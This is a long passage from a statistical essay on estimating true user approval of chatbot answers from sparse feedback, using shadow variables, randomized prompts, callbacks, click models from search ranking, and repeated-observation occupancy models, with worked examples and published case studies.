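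| Approval if code runs | Approval if code fails | Standard error of the first figure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 3 points |
| 70% | 60% | 11 points |
| 66% | 64% | over 60 points |

In the last row, the company would need several million showings of each kind to get back to an error of 3 points.

Bücker also reanalyzed a study he had co-written about a German bank. The bank had 9,780 credit applications but saw repayment only for the 4,000 it accepted. The original study used "months at current address" as its shadow variable because it predicted acceptance least of all the characteristics. But it also barely predicted repayment, scoring 0.33 on a test of relevance where the usual standard is 10. Four of the bank's 13 characteristics passed a test of exclusion, but none of those four scored above 3 for relevance.

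With feedback, a good shadow variable is usually related to who responds, because it affects approval and approval affects responding. Looking for a variable unrelated to who responds is therefore a mistake, though a natural one. In the thumbs example, 6% of users respond when the code runs and 7.5% when it fails. The exclusion restriction requires only that this difference disappear once we account for what each user thought.

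### Is correctness a valid shadow variable?

One obvious candidate is whether the answer was objectively correct. Chen and colleagues list this among the things worth measuring, since it should indicate how satisfied users are, and its only effect on whether they respond is plausibly through their satisfaction. A company can also check it for users who don't respond, at least for code and for questions with known answers.

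I think it probably fails the exclusion restriction, for a few reasons.

The first problem is that thumbs don't record how strongly someone approves or disapproves. Someone who likes a correct answer may be delighted that it solved their problem, while someone who likes an incorrect one may just have found it well written. Both count as approvers, but if delighted people react more, e₁ is higher for correct answers. Similarly, someone who dislikes a correct answer may be mildly annoyed by its length, while someone who dislikes an incorrect one may have wasted an afternoon on it. If angrier people react more, e₀ is higher for incorrect answers. The same problem can affect any shadow variable that works by making answers better or worse. Star ratings would reduce it, but they need a shadow variable with more values.

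Whether users react also depends on when a reply comes in the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users often skip the thumbs up on early clarifying replies and react to the final, concrete answer. A correct answer is more likely to be the final one, because an incorrect one tends to lead to more questions.

Thumbs may also vary with the type of request, as copying does in the example from Wang and colleagues. If the chatbot is correct more often on some types of question than others, correctness will partly be a proxy for the type of question. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to similar questions can fix this problem.

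An error that users don't notice can't affect how readily they respond or whether they approve in the moment. Using only such errors could therefore help satisfy the exclusion restriction, but they would fail the relevance condition. Chen and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which making a measurement more informative about the outcome may weaken exclusion.

A modest violation can undo most of the correction. Suppose approval is 80% for correct answers and 50% for incorrect ones, and disapprovers respond 10% of the time, as before. But approvers now respond 6% of the time when the answer is correct and 4% when it isn't. Correct answers then draw 4.8% thumbs up and 2% thumbs down, and incorrect answers draw 2% and 5%. The raw shares of thumbs up are 71% and 29%. Solving the two equations gives 72% and 30%, barely closer to the true 80% and 50%. The implied propensities, 6.7% for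 approvers and 7.1% for disapprovers, look plausible, so they don't reveal the error.

Chen and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which replaces the exclusion restriction with a limit on how badly it fails. Suppose approvers of correct answers are between 1/1.5 and 1.5 times as likely to respond as approvers of incorrect ones, and e₀ is the same for both. The same thumbs then imply that approval is between 68% and 80% for correct answers and between 19% and 50% for incorrect ones. Approval of incorrect answers is very uncertain, but under these assumptions people definitely prefer the correct ones.

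## Can prompting people to react separate the two?

Prompting people to react narrows the range of approval rates that fit the data, provided they can report disapproval as well as approval. If they can only leave hearts, prompting just raises the lowest rate that fits. In either case, identifying a single rate requires a further assumption.

A randomly assigned request to rate an answer can serve as an instrument, which here means a variable that affects how readily people react but not what they think. Suppose a chatbot picks half of its conversations at random and ends them by asking "Was this helpful?" More of those users will respond, but approval should be the same in both halves because only chance decided who saw the question. A shadow variable, such as whether the code in an answer runs, should instead affect what people think but not how readily they say so.

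Randomizing the requests matters because if a chatbot asked only after long conversations, the effect of asking couldn't be separated from the effect of whatever made those conversations long. Even a randomized request could change what people think, so the exclusion restriction is still an assumption.

### With hearts alone

Let e be the propensity to react without the request and e′ the propensity with it. Approval is the same in both halves, so the two reaction rates are

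s = a × e and s′ = a × e′.

If we divide one by the other, approval cancels:

s′/s = e′/e.

So we learn the factor by which the request multiplied the propensity. Suppose the request raises the share of a chatbot's answers that get hearts from 0.1% to 5%, a 50-fold increase. Approval could be 10%, with the propensity rising from 1% to 50%, or it could be 100%, with the propensity rising from 0.1% to 5%. The data rule out only approval below 5%, since approval must be at least as high as the reaction rate in each half.

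Comparing two kinds of message tells us a little more. Suppose the same request raises hearts on farewells from 0.2% to 4%. Farewells then get hearts at twice the rate of answers when the chatbot doesn't ask, but at a lower rate when it does. If both kinds of message had the same propensity in each half of the experiment, the ratio of their reaction rates would be the same in both halves. So the two kinds of message must differ in propensity in at least one half, but we can't tell which ranking is right.

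### With thumbs up and thumbs down

Now suppose users have both buttons and press them truthfully. The request raises thumbs up from 4% of conversations to 40%, and thumbs down from 2% to 15%. As before, e₁ is the probability that an approver responds and e₀ the probability that a disapprover does, with a prime for the prompted half:

a × e₁ = 4%
a × e₁′ = 40%
(1 − a) × e₀ = 2%
(1 − a) × e₀′ = 15%

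That makes four equations with five unknowns. We can pick any value for approval and solve each equation for its propensity, as long as no propensity exceeds 100%. At least 40% of users must therefore approve and at least 15% must disapprove, so approval lies between 40% and 85%. If approval is 40%, every approver answers the request but only a quarter of disapprovers do. If it is 85%, every disapprover answers, along with 47% of approvers.

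These are the worst-case bounds for the prompted half. The unprompted half's bounds, 4% and 98%, don't narrow them. A company that wanted only the bounds could prompt everyone.

Testing more versions of the request doesn't help, because each version adds two observed rates and two new propensities, so there is always one more unknown than there are rates. Like two versions of the request, a two-valued shadow variable gives four rates, but it has only four unknowns (two approval rates and two propensities), so it can determine approval exactly.

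### From a range to a single rate

One way to get a single rate is to assume that the request raises the response rate by the same number of percentage points, d, among approvers and disapprovers. Thumbs up then rise by a × d, which is 36 points, and thumbs down by (1 − a) × d, which is 13 points. Adding the two gives d = 49 points, so

a = 36/(36 + 13) ≈ 73%.

If the request instead raises response by d₁ points among approvers and d₀ among disapprovers, then

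(rise in thumbs up)/(rise in thumbs down) = [a/(1 − a)] × (d₁/d₀).

This has the same form as the formula for raw thumbs, but the experiment has replaced the unknown ratio e₁/e₀ with another unknown ratio. This helps only if we have better reason to think that a request raises both groups' response rates by the same number of points than that both groups react at the same rate without one. If either group's response rate might rise by up to 1.5 times as many points as the other's, approval could be anywhere from 65% to 81%.

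We could avoid the assumption by getting nearly everyone to respond. If 98% of people answered the request, the bounds would be only two percentage points apart. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, discusses a proposal to pick some non-respondents at random and make every possible effort to get their answers. He notes that it is hard to get a 40% response rate even in academic surveys with months of fieldwork.

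Another route is to extrapolate from the people whom the request brought in. Assume monotone response, meaning that nobody who would have responded anyway stays silent because of the request. We can then divide users into three groups:

- 6% respond without a request, and 67% of them approve.
- 49% respond only if asked, and 36/49, or 73%, of them approve.
- 45% stay silent either way, and we know nothing about their approval.

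If we assume only monotone response, 73% is the approval rate of the middle group, not of everyone. If approval also never falls as people get more reluctant to respond, at least 73% of the last group approve, and overall approval is between 73% and 85%. If approval rises in a straight line from the person most ready to respond to the most reluctant, overall approval is 78%.

Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Kathleen Wirth proposed a different condition in 2017, that the request does not interact with the selection bias. In its simplest form, the gap in approval between people who respond and people who stay silent must be the same with and without the request. This also gives 78%, because the gap is constant when approval changes in a straight line with readiness. If we line people up by readiness, the midpoints of the responding and silent groups are half the line apart wherever the division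 falls.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*, object that such conditions limit the selection bias in advance and may therefore understate the uncertainty. They assume instead that the instrument multiplies the probability of silence by the same factor for everyone. In the thumbs example, the request would have to get the same fraction of otherwise silent approvers and otherwise silent disapprovers to respond. The people who respond only because of the request then represent everyone who is silent without it, so 73% of the silent approve. Adding the few who respond unprompted leaves overall approval at 73%.

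Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016) worked out when an instrument identifies the full distribution of answers in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*. Bailey uses a condition from that paper. His version assumes that the request multiplies the odds of responding by the same factor for approvers and disapprovers, which gives 77% here.

### Paying for reviews on Airbnb

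The estimates for the thumbs example are close together, but they needn't be. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyzes an experiment that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016. It covered about 655,000 listings that had no reviews and whose guest had not left one within about eight or nine days of checking out. Airbnb sent all of these guests a reminder to write a review, and for a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for doing so.

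The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24% to 37%. If we count five stars as approval and anything less as disapproval, approving reviews rose from 15.2% to 21.5% of stays, and disapproving ones from 9.0% to 15.6%. We can apply each of the assumptions above to these figures.

| Assumption | Approval in the thumbs example | Guests who would give five stars |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond a valid instrument | 40% to 85% | 21% to 84% |
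| Response rises by equally many points in both groups | 73% | 49% |
| Silence falls by the same factor in both groups | 73% | 52% |
| Odds of responding rise by the same factor in both groups | 77% | 37% |
| The gap between responders and the silent stays the same | 78% | 34% |

Of the guests who left a review without the coupon, 63% gave five stars. Every assumption that yields a single rate puts the true figure lower, between 34% and 52%, because the coupon drew reviews from less enthusiastic guests. The experiment can't determine which estimate is right. Sampling error is tiny with this many stays, so the estimates differ almost entirely because of their assumptions.

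Some evidence also suggests that the coupon influenced some guests more than others. Reviewed stays were shorter and cheaper on average when Airbnb offered the coupon, which Fradkin and Holtz attribute to budget-conscious travelers responding to it more. If such travelers are easier or harder to please than others, the coupon raised the review rate by different amounts among approvers and disapprovers. Even with the coupon, guests who had complained to Airbnb during their stay were less likely than others to leave a review.

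### A survey with known answers

To find out which assumptions work, we need a case where someone knows what the silent people would have said. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studies one. In April 2020, Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to take part in a survey about work during the first Covid lockdown. Most were invited to respond online, and the agency randomly assigned each of these people a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they took part. The agency also had administrative records of earnings and employment for the whole population, including those who didn't take part.

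Participation was 45.7% with no incentive and 51.6% with the two highest incentives. The extra participants made the survey less accurate. Before the lockdown, participants in the no-incentive group had earned 18% more than the population average, compared with 30% more in the high-incentive group.

Even without the records, the random incentives would have revealed a problem. Among participants, 7.5% of those offered nothing had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those offered a high incentive. If taking part had nothing to do with people's answers, the two figures should have been similar. A chatbot company could run this test by comparing the share of thumbs up with and without a request. But equal shares wouldn't rule out bias. If satisfied and dissatisfied users react at different rates, and the request multiplies both rates by the same factor, the share of thumbs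 up stays the same.

Dutz and colleagues then tried to estimate the population averages from participants' data alone. The true share of adults employed before the lockdown was 57%.

| Method | Estimated employment before the lockdown |
|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Worst-case bounds using the random incentives | 34% to 83% |
| Straight-line extrapolation | 77% |
| Heckman's selection model | 83% |

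The bounds contained the true value but were wide, and the single estimates were far too high. Extrapolation also failed under the weaker assumption that average earnings move in one direction as people get more reluctant to take part. It put average monthly earnings between $5,813 and $8,463, when the true figure was $3,096.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth's condition doesn't fit these data either. It requires the difference in employment between participants and non-participants to be the same with no incentive as with a high one. Based on the published figures, participants were more likely to have been employed by about 11 percentage points with no incentive and about 22 with a high one.

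Dutz and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing two reasons for silence. Some people saw the invitation and decided that it wasn't worth their time, and these tended to be people with well-paid work. Others never saw it, and they tended to have weaker ties to the labor market. Incentives brought in the first kind and reminder emails the second:

| Who took part | Share of the population | Monthly earnings before the lockdown |
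|---|---|---|
| Before the late-April reminder, even without an incentive | 38% | $3,746 |
| Before that reminder, but only with a high incentive | 5% | $6,766 |
| Only after that reminder, even without an incentive | 7% | $3,244 |

Extrapolating from the people who responded when offered money assumes that all the remaining non-participants were busy high earners, but many of them had probably just missed the email.

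Dutz and colleagues built a model that includes both people who never saw the invitation and people who saw it but didn't respond. In one version, they assumed that 40% of people never saw an invitation, a figure they chose with the agency's survey experts, and that seeing it was unrelated to how much incentive a person needed. They also assumed that outcomes rise with reluctance and fall with how late people see the invitation. The resulting bounds contained the true value for five of six outcomes. A tighter version put earnings before the lockdown between $4,171 and $4,376. This was still about a third too high, but much closer than the other methods' estimates. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) points out that the model requires both random incentives and repeated attempts to collect data.

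Chatbot users also have more than one reason for not reacting. Some never notice the buttons, and others notice them but don't bother to click. A pop-up may reach the first group and a reward may persuade the second, but the two groups may not be equally satisfied.

These estimates can be very imprecise when a request has only a modest effect. In the Norwegian survey, the high incentive raised participation by about six points, so the estimate for the people it brought in depends on a small difference between two large groups. An estimated 102% of them had been employed, with a standard error of 20 points.

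### Asking about politics, and asking for a blood test

Bailey tested random requests in a 2019 American survey by the polling firm Ipsos. The firm asked 1,805 people political questions in the usual way, and 61% answered. It let another 1,768 choose between politics, sports, movies and health, and counted only those who picked politics as respondents, which reduced the response rate to 22%. A request that discourages people from responding works as an instrument just as well as one that encourages them, as long as it affects whether they respond and not their opinions.

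Bailey looked for the effect of opinion on responding that would make the reweighted answers match in both groups. 77% of respondents said they were absolutely certain to vote. Conventional weighting lowered this to 75%, while the instrument lowered it to about 57%, which Bailey notes is closer to typical midterm turnout. The instrument made almost no difference to estimated national approval of Donald Trump, but among white Midwesterners it raised the estimate from 43% with conventional weighting to 58%.

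That result fits with polls underestimating Trump's support in the Midwest in 2016 and 2020, but this agreement isn't a direct test, because no one measured the views of people who didn't respond. Bailey says his method fails if the treatment affects people with different opinions differently, and that it could then do worse than ordinary weighting.

The choice of topics may well have had such an effect. In both groups, a little over a third of people never responded to Ipsos, so they never saw the choice. The difference in response rates came almost entirely from 711 people who preferred another topic, and people who would rather discuss sports are probably less likely to vote. As in Norway, where this kind of inference failed, the method uses those 711 people to draw conclusions about the people who never responded, who may simply have been busy.

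Estimates also depend on the assumed mathematical form. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* used gift vouchers as an instrument for agreeing to an HIV test. Among the women who took the test, 27% had HIV. The corrected estimate for all women was 33% when the hidden influences on consent and infection were assumed to be jointly normal, as in Heckman's model, and 39% under a different joint distribution. The confidence intervals were wide, at 23% to 42% and 31% to 47%.

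### Asking more than once

Survey organizations often contact people again if they don't respond, and record how many attempts it took. An old way to use these records is to assume that people who never respond resemble those who responded late. Miao, Li and Sun (2021), in *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data*, note that the evidence for this assumption is conflicting and propose a different one.

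For a yes-or-no question and two attempts, there are again four observed rates and five unknowns. The unknowns are approval and the chances that approvers and disapprovers respond to each attempt. Miao and colleagues supply the missing equation by assuming "stableness of resistance", which means that the ratio of an approver's odds of responding to a disapprover's is the same on both attempts.

Suppose a company asks 1,000 users to rate an answer, and asks the silent ones again the next day.

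| | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Still silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 350 | 240 | 410 |
| Second request | 70 | 30 | 310 |

Let k be the odds of responding to the first request divided by the odds of responding to the second. Stable resistance means that k is the same for approvers and disapprovers. A little algebra shows that, within each group,

(responses to the first request)/(responses to the second) = k + (odds of responding to the first).

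The ratio on the left is 350/70 = 5 for approvers and 240/30 = 8 for disapprovers, so their odds of responding to the first request are 5 − k and 8 − k. Dividing each group's first responses by its odds gives the number who stayed silent, and the two numbers must add up to 410:

350/(5 − k) + 240/(8 − k) = 410.

k = 4 is the only solution that leaves both odds positive. Of the silent users, 350 therefore approved and 60 disapproved, which means 700 of the 1,000 users approved, or 70%. The raw share of thumbs up was only 61%. If we had assumed that users who never responded resembled those who responded to the second request, we would have estimated 64%.

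This method needs no random assignment or instrument. Miao and colleagues applied it to the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, whose interviewers tried up to about 30 times to reach a household. Their results suggest that households with high housing costs were less likely to respond.

They acknowledge that they can't use the data to test whether resistance is stable. They consider stability plausible when the reason for silence, such as embarrassment about the answer, stays the same between attempts, or when the attempts come close together. It is less plausible when the second attempt reaches people who missed the first.

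The Norwegian survey gives a rough idea of what can go wrong. If we treat everything before the late-April reminder as the first attempt, the published figures for people offered no incentive imply that about 35% of adults had been employed, when the true figure was 57%. People who responded to the reminder had lower employment, and the method extrapolates from this that the remaining non-participants were mostly out of work. Extrapolating from the incentives erred in the opposite direction, because the incentives brought in high earners.

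### When the request changes the answer

All these methods require that the request doesn't affect what people report. A pop-up that interrupts someone's work might annoy them enough to lower their opinion of the chatbot. A request might also make people reconsider an answer they would otherwise have used and forgotten. They would then report their approval on reflection, while users who react unprompted report their approval in the moment, so the two halves of the experiment would measure different things.

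Paying people for reviews may make them rate more generously. Fradkin and Holtz found that the coupon lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41, but that reviews written for a coupon were associated with worse experiences than unpaid reviews with the same number of stars. If some guests gave five stars to a stay they would have given four without the coupon, the estimates in the Airbnb table are too high.

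People may also press a button just to make the request go away. Suppose that 10% of users in the thumbs example do this and all press thumbs up, perhaps because it is the larger button. Only 26 of the 36 extra points of thumbs up are real, so the equal-points formula should give 26/(26 + 13), or 67%, instead of 73%. If these users instead press each button equally often, it should give 31/(31 + 8), or 79%.

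Careless responses also make the bounds unreliable. When careless users all press thumbs up, the lower bound falls from 40% to 30%. When they split evenly between thumbs up and thumbs down, the bounds become 35% and 90%. A more insistent request might therefore produce more responses but less information about approval.

Dutz and colleagues could check for such effects because some survey questions asked for facts already in the agency's records. Participants' answers matched those records 98% of the time on whether they had applied for unemployment benefits and 95% of the time on whether they lived with children. These rates barely varied with the incentive.

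A chatbot company has no such records, but it could compare users who saw the request with those who didn't on something it observes for everyone, such as how often they come back. A difference would suggest that the request changed their experience. But people who press a button at random to dismiss a pop-up may come back as often as everyone else, so this comparison wouldn't detect careless answers.

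## What is learned from showing the same item in different positions?

Showing the same item in different positions reveals how much position affects reactions. If position is the only thing that affects how readily approvers react, we can then rank items by approval. This condition is roughly plausible for search results but not for chatbot messages, because approvers react more readily to some messages than to others, even in the same position.

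People click the first result of a web search far more often than the tenth, partly because search engines try to put the best result first and partly because many people never look as far as the tenth. A company that wants to use clicks to improve its rankings has to separate these causes, and a research field called unbiased learning to rank studies this problem.

### The examination hypothesis

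Researchers in this field usually assume that a person clicks a result if they looked at it and found it relevant, and not otherwise. This is the examination hypothesis. In its simplest form, the position-based click model, the chance of a click on item x in position k is

P(click) = o(k) × r(x),

where o(k) is the chance that someone looks at position k and r(x) is the chance that they find the item relevant. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, describe this model as foundational and still in wide use.

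This is the product formula again, with relevance as approval and looking as the propensity to react. People decide whether to click after seeing only a title and a summary, so "relevant" means that a result looked promising, not that the page turned out to be good. The product formula allowed each item its own propensity, but here all items in the same position share one. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) states the premise that whether someone examines a result "only depends on the position".

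The model therefore needs two exclusion restrictions. Position must affect whether people look at an item but not how relevant it is, and which item is shown must affect only relevance. A randomized request to rate an answer needed only a restriction like the first, which is why we couldn't use it to rank items by their hearts. With both restrictions, we can compare two items in the same position by dividing their click rates, because o(k) cancels. To compare items in different positions, we also need to know how much more often people look at one position than the other.

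### An example with three positions

Suppose a search engine always lists three pages about bicycle repair in the order A, B, C, and 40%, 24% and 18% of users click on them, respectively. Two explanations fit these numbers exactly. Users may look at all three positions equally often, with A being the most relevant page. Or 80% may look at the first position, 40% at the second and 20% at the third, with the pages being relevant to 50%, 60% and 90% of users, so that C is the most relevant.

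Now suppose the engine swaps A and B for some users, chosen at random. Users click each page twice as often in the first position as in the second, so they must look at the first position twice as often. In the first position, they click B 48% of the time and A 40% of the time, so B is 1.2 times as relevant. But C has never moved, so its relevance could be anything from 18% to 100%.

If the engine also shows B in the third position for some users, the log looks like this:

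| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 40% | 20% | Never shown |
| Page B | 48% | 24% | 12% |
| Page C | Never shown | Never shown | 18% |

When each is shown in the third position, C gets 1.5 times as many clicks as B, so it is 1.5 times as relevant. The engine usually ranked the items in reverse order of relevance.

As with hearts, one unknown multiplier remains, so the log doesn't determine the level of relevance. But neither relevance nor the chance that a user looks can exceed 100%, so A must be relevant to between 40% and 56% of users and C to between 72% and 100%.

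Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, turned this reasoning into a general test. Each position is a dot, and a line joins two dots whenever some item has appeared in both positions. They proved that relevance is identifiable up to one multiplier if and only if the lines connect all the dots. In the example, the original log has three dots and no lines. Swapping A and B connects positions 1 and 2, and showing B third connects position 3 to the others.

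To see why, suppose that a second set of values, r′ and o′, predicts the same clicks. Then

r(x)/r′(x) = o′(k)/o(k).

The left side depends only on the item and the right side only on the position. So if an item appears in two positions, the ratio must be the same for both, and if the graph is connected, the ratio is the same everywhere. If the graph has separate parts, each part can have its own multiplier, and we can rank items within a part but not across parts.

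Joining K separate parts of the graph takes only K − 1 swaps, which can come from any search because the model assumes that position has the same effect in all searches. Without those swaps, more data doesn't help. Chen and colleagues simulated a log whose graph had two parts and fitted three standard models to it. All three predicted clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates had correlations of only 0.58 to 0.83 with the true values. Adding one well-chosen swap raised the correlations to between 0.98 and 1.

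Real logs can also fail the test, especially when researchers assume that looking depends on more than position. Chen and colleagues checked TianGong-ST, a large log from the Chinese search engine Sogou. When they allowed the chance of a look to depend on the type of result as well as its position, the graph had 20,704 dots in 2,900 separate parts. Researchers can join the parts without new data by assuming that people look equally often at two similar positions in different parts, but the ranking gets worse if this assumption is far from true.

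### Two towers

Companies such as Airbnb and Yandex use a version of this model with two neural networks, called towers. One tower scores the item using its content, and the other scores the position, sometimes along with details such as the user's device. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a click probability:

P(click) = σ(θₖ + γₓ).

Here θₖ is the position's score, γₓ is the item's score and σ is the logistic function. The company trains both towers on clicks and then ranks results with the item tower alone. Adding scores multiplies the odds of a click, not its probability, but the two are nearly equal when clicks are rare.

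Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when this model recovers relevance. If each item appears in only one position, we can add any constant to a position's score and subtract it from the scores of all the items shown there. This can change the ranking without changing the predicted clicks. If an item appears in two positions, both must have the same constant. When shared items connect all the positions, directly or through other positions, only one constant remains for the whole log. Engineers usually remove it by setting the first position's score to zero, which doesn't affect the ranking. Because this choice is arbitrary, the scores don't show the absolute level of relevance.

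Many searches are so rare that their results hardly ever change position. Hager and colleagues proved that similar items can then replace swaps. If nearly identical pages appear in positions 1 and 2, and relevance is a continuous function of a page's features, the two pages must have nearly the same relevance. Suppose the two pages' item scores differ by at most 0.1, both in reality and in the model. The constants for the two positions can then differ by at most 0.2, which leaves the relative odds uncertain by a factor of about 1.2.

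Simulations with a million search sessions confirmed this. When the ranking never varied, a model with a separate score for each item failed to recover the effect of position, but models that used features did. Companies may find the conditions hard to meet in practice. The more features a model uses, the fewer items are nearly identical, and a deep network may give very different scores to similar pages.

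### Why better rankings can produce worse training data

Earlier research had found that two-tower models got worse as the system that produced the log got better at ranking. This is a problem for companies, which keep trying to improve their rankings. One cause is that a system that always uses the same order never swaps items between positions. But Hager and colleagues found that the models can still get worse even when the positions are linked.

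If the model can describe users' behavior correctly and its parameters are identifiable, the way the system ranked items provably makes no difference. If the model is wrong in some respect, its errors may be related to where the system placed items, and training will then mistakenly fit those errors as effects of position.

In an invented example, every search returns one official page, which 40% of users click, and one unofficial page, which 20% click, and position has no effect on clicks. The ranking system uses data on which page is official to put that page first 90% of the time. The two-tower model lacks that data, so its inputs are the same for both pages. The click rate is 38% in the first position and 22% in the second, and the model wrongly attributes the difference to position. It then gives too little weight to any feature that official pages tend to share.

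The distortion depends on how predictably the system sorts items by something the model gets wrong, not on whether the ranking is good. In the simulations, a system that put the worst items first distorted the estimates as much as a good one did. Some of the decline in earlier studies also came from how researchers simulated a good ranking. They sorted items by experts' ratings, which the model's features couldn't fully predict. When Hager and colleagues instead used a ranking system trained on those features, the decline shrank greatly.

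They first recommend fixing the model. If that isn't possible, they suggest weighting each showing by 1 divided by the probability that the system would put that item in that position. In the example, an official page in first place gets a weight of 1/0.9 and an unofficial one gets 1/0.1. Both positions then have a weighted click rate of 30%, so the false effect of position disappears. In the simulations, weighting removed the extra distortion caused by the ranking but not the bias from the faulty model. Weighting also requires some randomness in placement, because if an item is never shown in a position, there are no showings to weight.

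### Limits on correcting clicks

Even if we know exactly how position affects clicks, many methods can correct for only some kinds of behavior. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, studied methods that adjust each click or non-click according to how the item was displayed and then average the results. This covers nearly all the methods that weight clicks by the chance of a look. Oosterhuis proved that they can give unbiased estimates only if the click rate is a straight-line function of relevance:

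P(click) = α × r(x) + β.

The numbers α and β can depend on how the item was displayed but not on its relevance. A positive β allows for people who click an irrelevant result because they trust the search engine. If α is 0.7 and β is 0.1, for example, a click rate of 45% implies a relevance of 50%.

The formula fails if people look at the whole page and choose one result with probability proportional to its relevance. Suppose the other results' relevances add up to 0.5. An item with a relevance of 0.5 then gets 50% of the choices, but an item with a relevance of 1 gets only 67%. The right correction depends on the item's own relevance, so we would have to know that relevance already to make it.

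Models that estimate relevance and position effects together, such as two-tower models, don't have this limit. But they are guaranteed to find the true relevances only if those are identifiable, and Oosterhuis found no general way to check this. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis note that many combinations of values usually fit the same clicks, and they designed a model that estimates a range for each quantity instead of a single number. They acknowledge that, in theory, their training method can still pick one of the best-fitting combinations and report no uncertainty, so a narrow range doesn't prove that the data determined the answer.

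### Tests on real search logs

Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on simulated clicks that they programmed to obey the examination hypothesis. In 2022 the Chinese search company Baidu released a log of 1.2 billion real search sessions, with experts' relevance ratings for about 7,000 searches. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) used part of this data to compare models with and without corrections for position.

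Four ways of estimating the effect of position gave similar answers, all showing a strong effect. Correcting for it made models better at predicting clicks but hardly changed how well their rankings matched the experts' ratings. On a score that adds up the ratings of the top ten results, giving more weight to higher places, a random order scored 6.69. One type of model scored 7.84 without a correction and 7.89 with one, and a better type scored 8.23 without and 8.22 with. Among whole language models trained on the clicks, the best scored 8.48 without a correction, while corrected versions of it scored 7.45 and 7.80. BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s that uses no clicks, scored higher than all of them, at 9.54.

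The study considers several explanations. The experts rated many pages that were less relevant than anything in the click log, so the models were tested on unfamiliar kinds of pages. Users' behavior may also be more complicated than the examination hypothesis allows. The study calls a lack of identifiability unlikely because the four estimates of the position effect agreed. This agreement is weak evidence, since all four methods assume that the item doesn't affect whether users look at it, and they would probably share any error caused by that assumption. The study also acknowledges that the pages hadn't changed position at random.

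Another possibility is that experts and users disagree about what is relevant. If so, a correction could bring a model closer to what users want without improving its score. Better click prediction doesn't show that a correction worked either, since the models in Chen and colleagues' simulation predicted clicks almost perfectly and still got relevance wrong.

Later work suggests that position isn't the only thing that matters. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), correcting for position alone made almost no difference on the Sogou log. Methods that also tried to correct for relevant results tending to appear first did slightly better. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) reports that in Baidu's data, people are more ready to click in searches that return more relevant results, which contradicts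 the premise that readiness to click depends only on position.

Clicks still contain useful information. On another set of Baidu searches, Yu and colleagues found that models trained on a language model's relevance ratings matched experts' judgments better overall, but models trained on clicks did better on the most common searches. They suggest that clicks reflect qualities such as a page's authority, which the language model had trouble judging from the text.

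### From search results to chatbots

A chatbot's messages have positions too. A message may come early or late in a conversation, and its heart button may be in plain view or hidden in a menu. A company could randomize the button's placement and fit a click model to the hearts.

Suppose answers get hearts 0.1% of the time when the button is visible and 0.02% when it is hidden, while farewells get 0.2% and 0.04%. Both kinds of message have appeared with both placements, so the graph is connected. Hiding the button cuts hearts by a factor of five for both, as the examination hypothesis predicts. The model would fit these rates perfectly, and its estimates would imply that people like farewells twice as much as answers.

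But if every propensity is a fifth as high when the button is hidden, all three earlier explanations of these hearts still fit, including the one in which people prefer answers. The model's conclusion depends on the assumption that the message itself has no effect on how readily approvers react.

The experiment would still be useful for removing the effect of the button. If most answers appeared with a visible button and most farewells with a hidden one, the company could use the results to put hearts on both kinds of message on a common scale. It couldn't adjust for the turn in the conversation this way, because moving a message to a different turn changes approval as well as the propensity to react. An explanation that helps at the start may be tedious repetition ten turns later.

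Search engineers sometimes deal with eye-catching results by adding features, such as a result's height on the screen, to the position tower. Adding a message's wording wouldn't solve the chatbot's problem. Wording also affects approval, so it would have to go into both towers, and the hearts would determine only the sum of its two effects. In the extreme case, every message has its own effect on the propensity to react. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could then rate all items as equally relevant, attribute every difference in clicks to other causes, and still predict the clicks correctly.

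In the graph, each wording is a separate dot, and linking two of them requires showing the same message with both. A company could do this for small changes, for example by adding "Let me know if this helped" to a random half of its answers. If that line doesn't change what people think of an answer, the difference in hearts measures how much it raises the propensity to react. But no rewording can turn an answer into a farewell while leaving approval unchanged, so answers and farewells would remain unlinked.

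## Can several reports or behaviors separate what one cannot?

Several reports or behaviors can separate approval from the propensity to react if approval is the only thing that links those reports or behaviors to each other. If satisfied users are more likely both to copy an answer and to thank the chatbot, then how often the two actions occur together helps us estimate how many users are satisfied. But people who copy a lot may also say thanks a lot, whatever they think of the answers, and then that estimate will be wrong.

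### Listening for toads

A volunteer who hears no toads at a pond can't tell whether there are none or they were quiet that night. In *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (2002), MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues describe a method that uses several visits to each site. It assumes that a species is either present at a site throughout the survey or absent throughout, that nobody reports it where it is absent, and that each visit to an occupied site gives a separate chance to detect it.

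The same reasoning works for hearts. Suppose a group of people see the same photo on two days and can tap a heart each time. 15% tap it on both days and 30% on exactly one. If approvers react with probability e on each day, independently, then

a × e² = 15%
a × 2e(1 − e) = 30%.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives e = 50%, so a = 60%. The 55% who never reacted consist of 40% who disapproved and 15% who approved but stayed silent twice.

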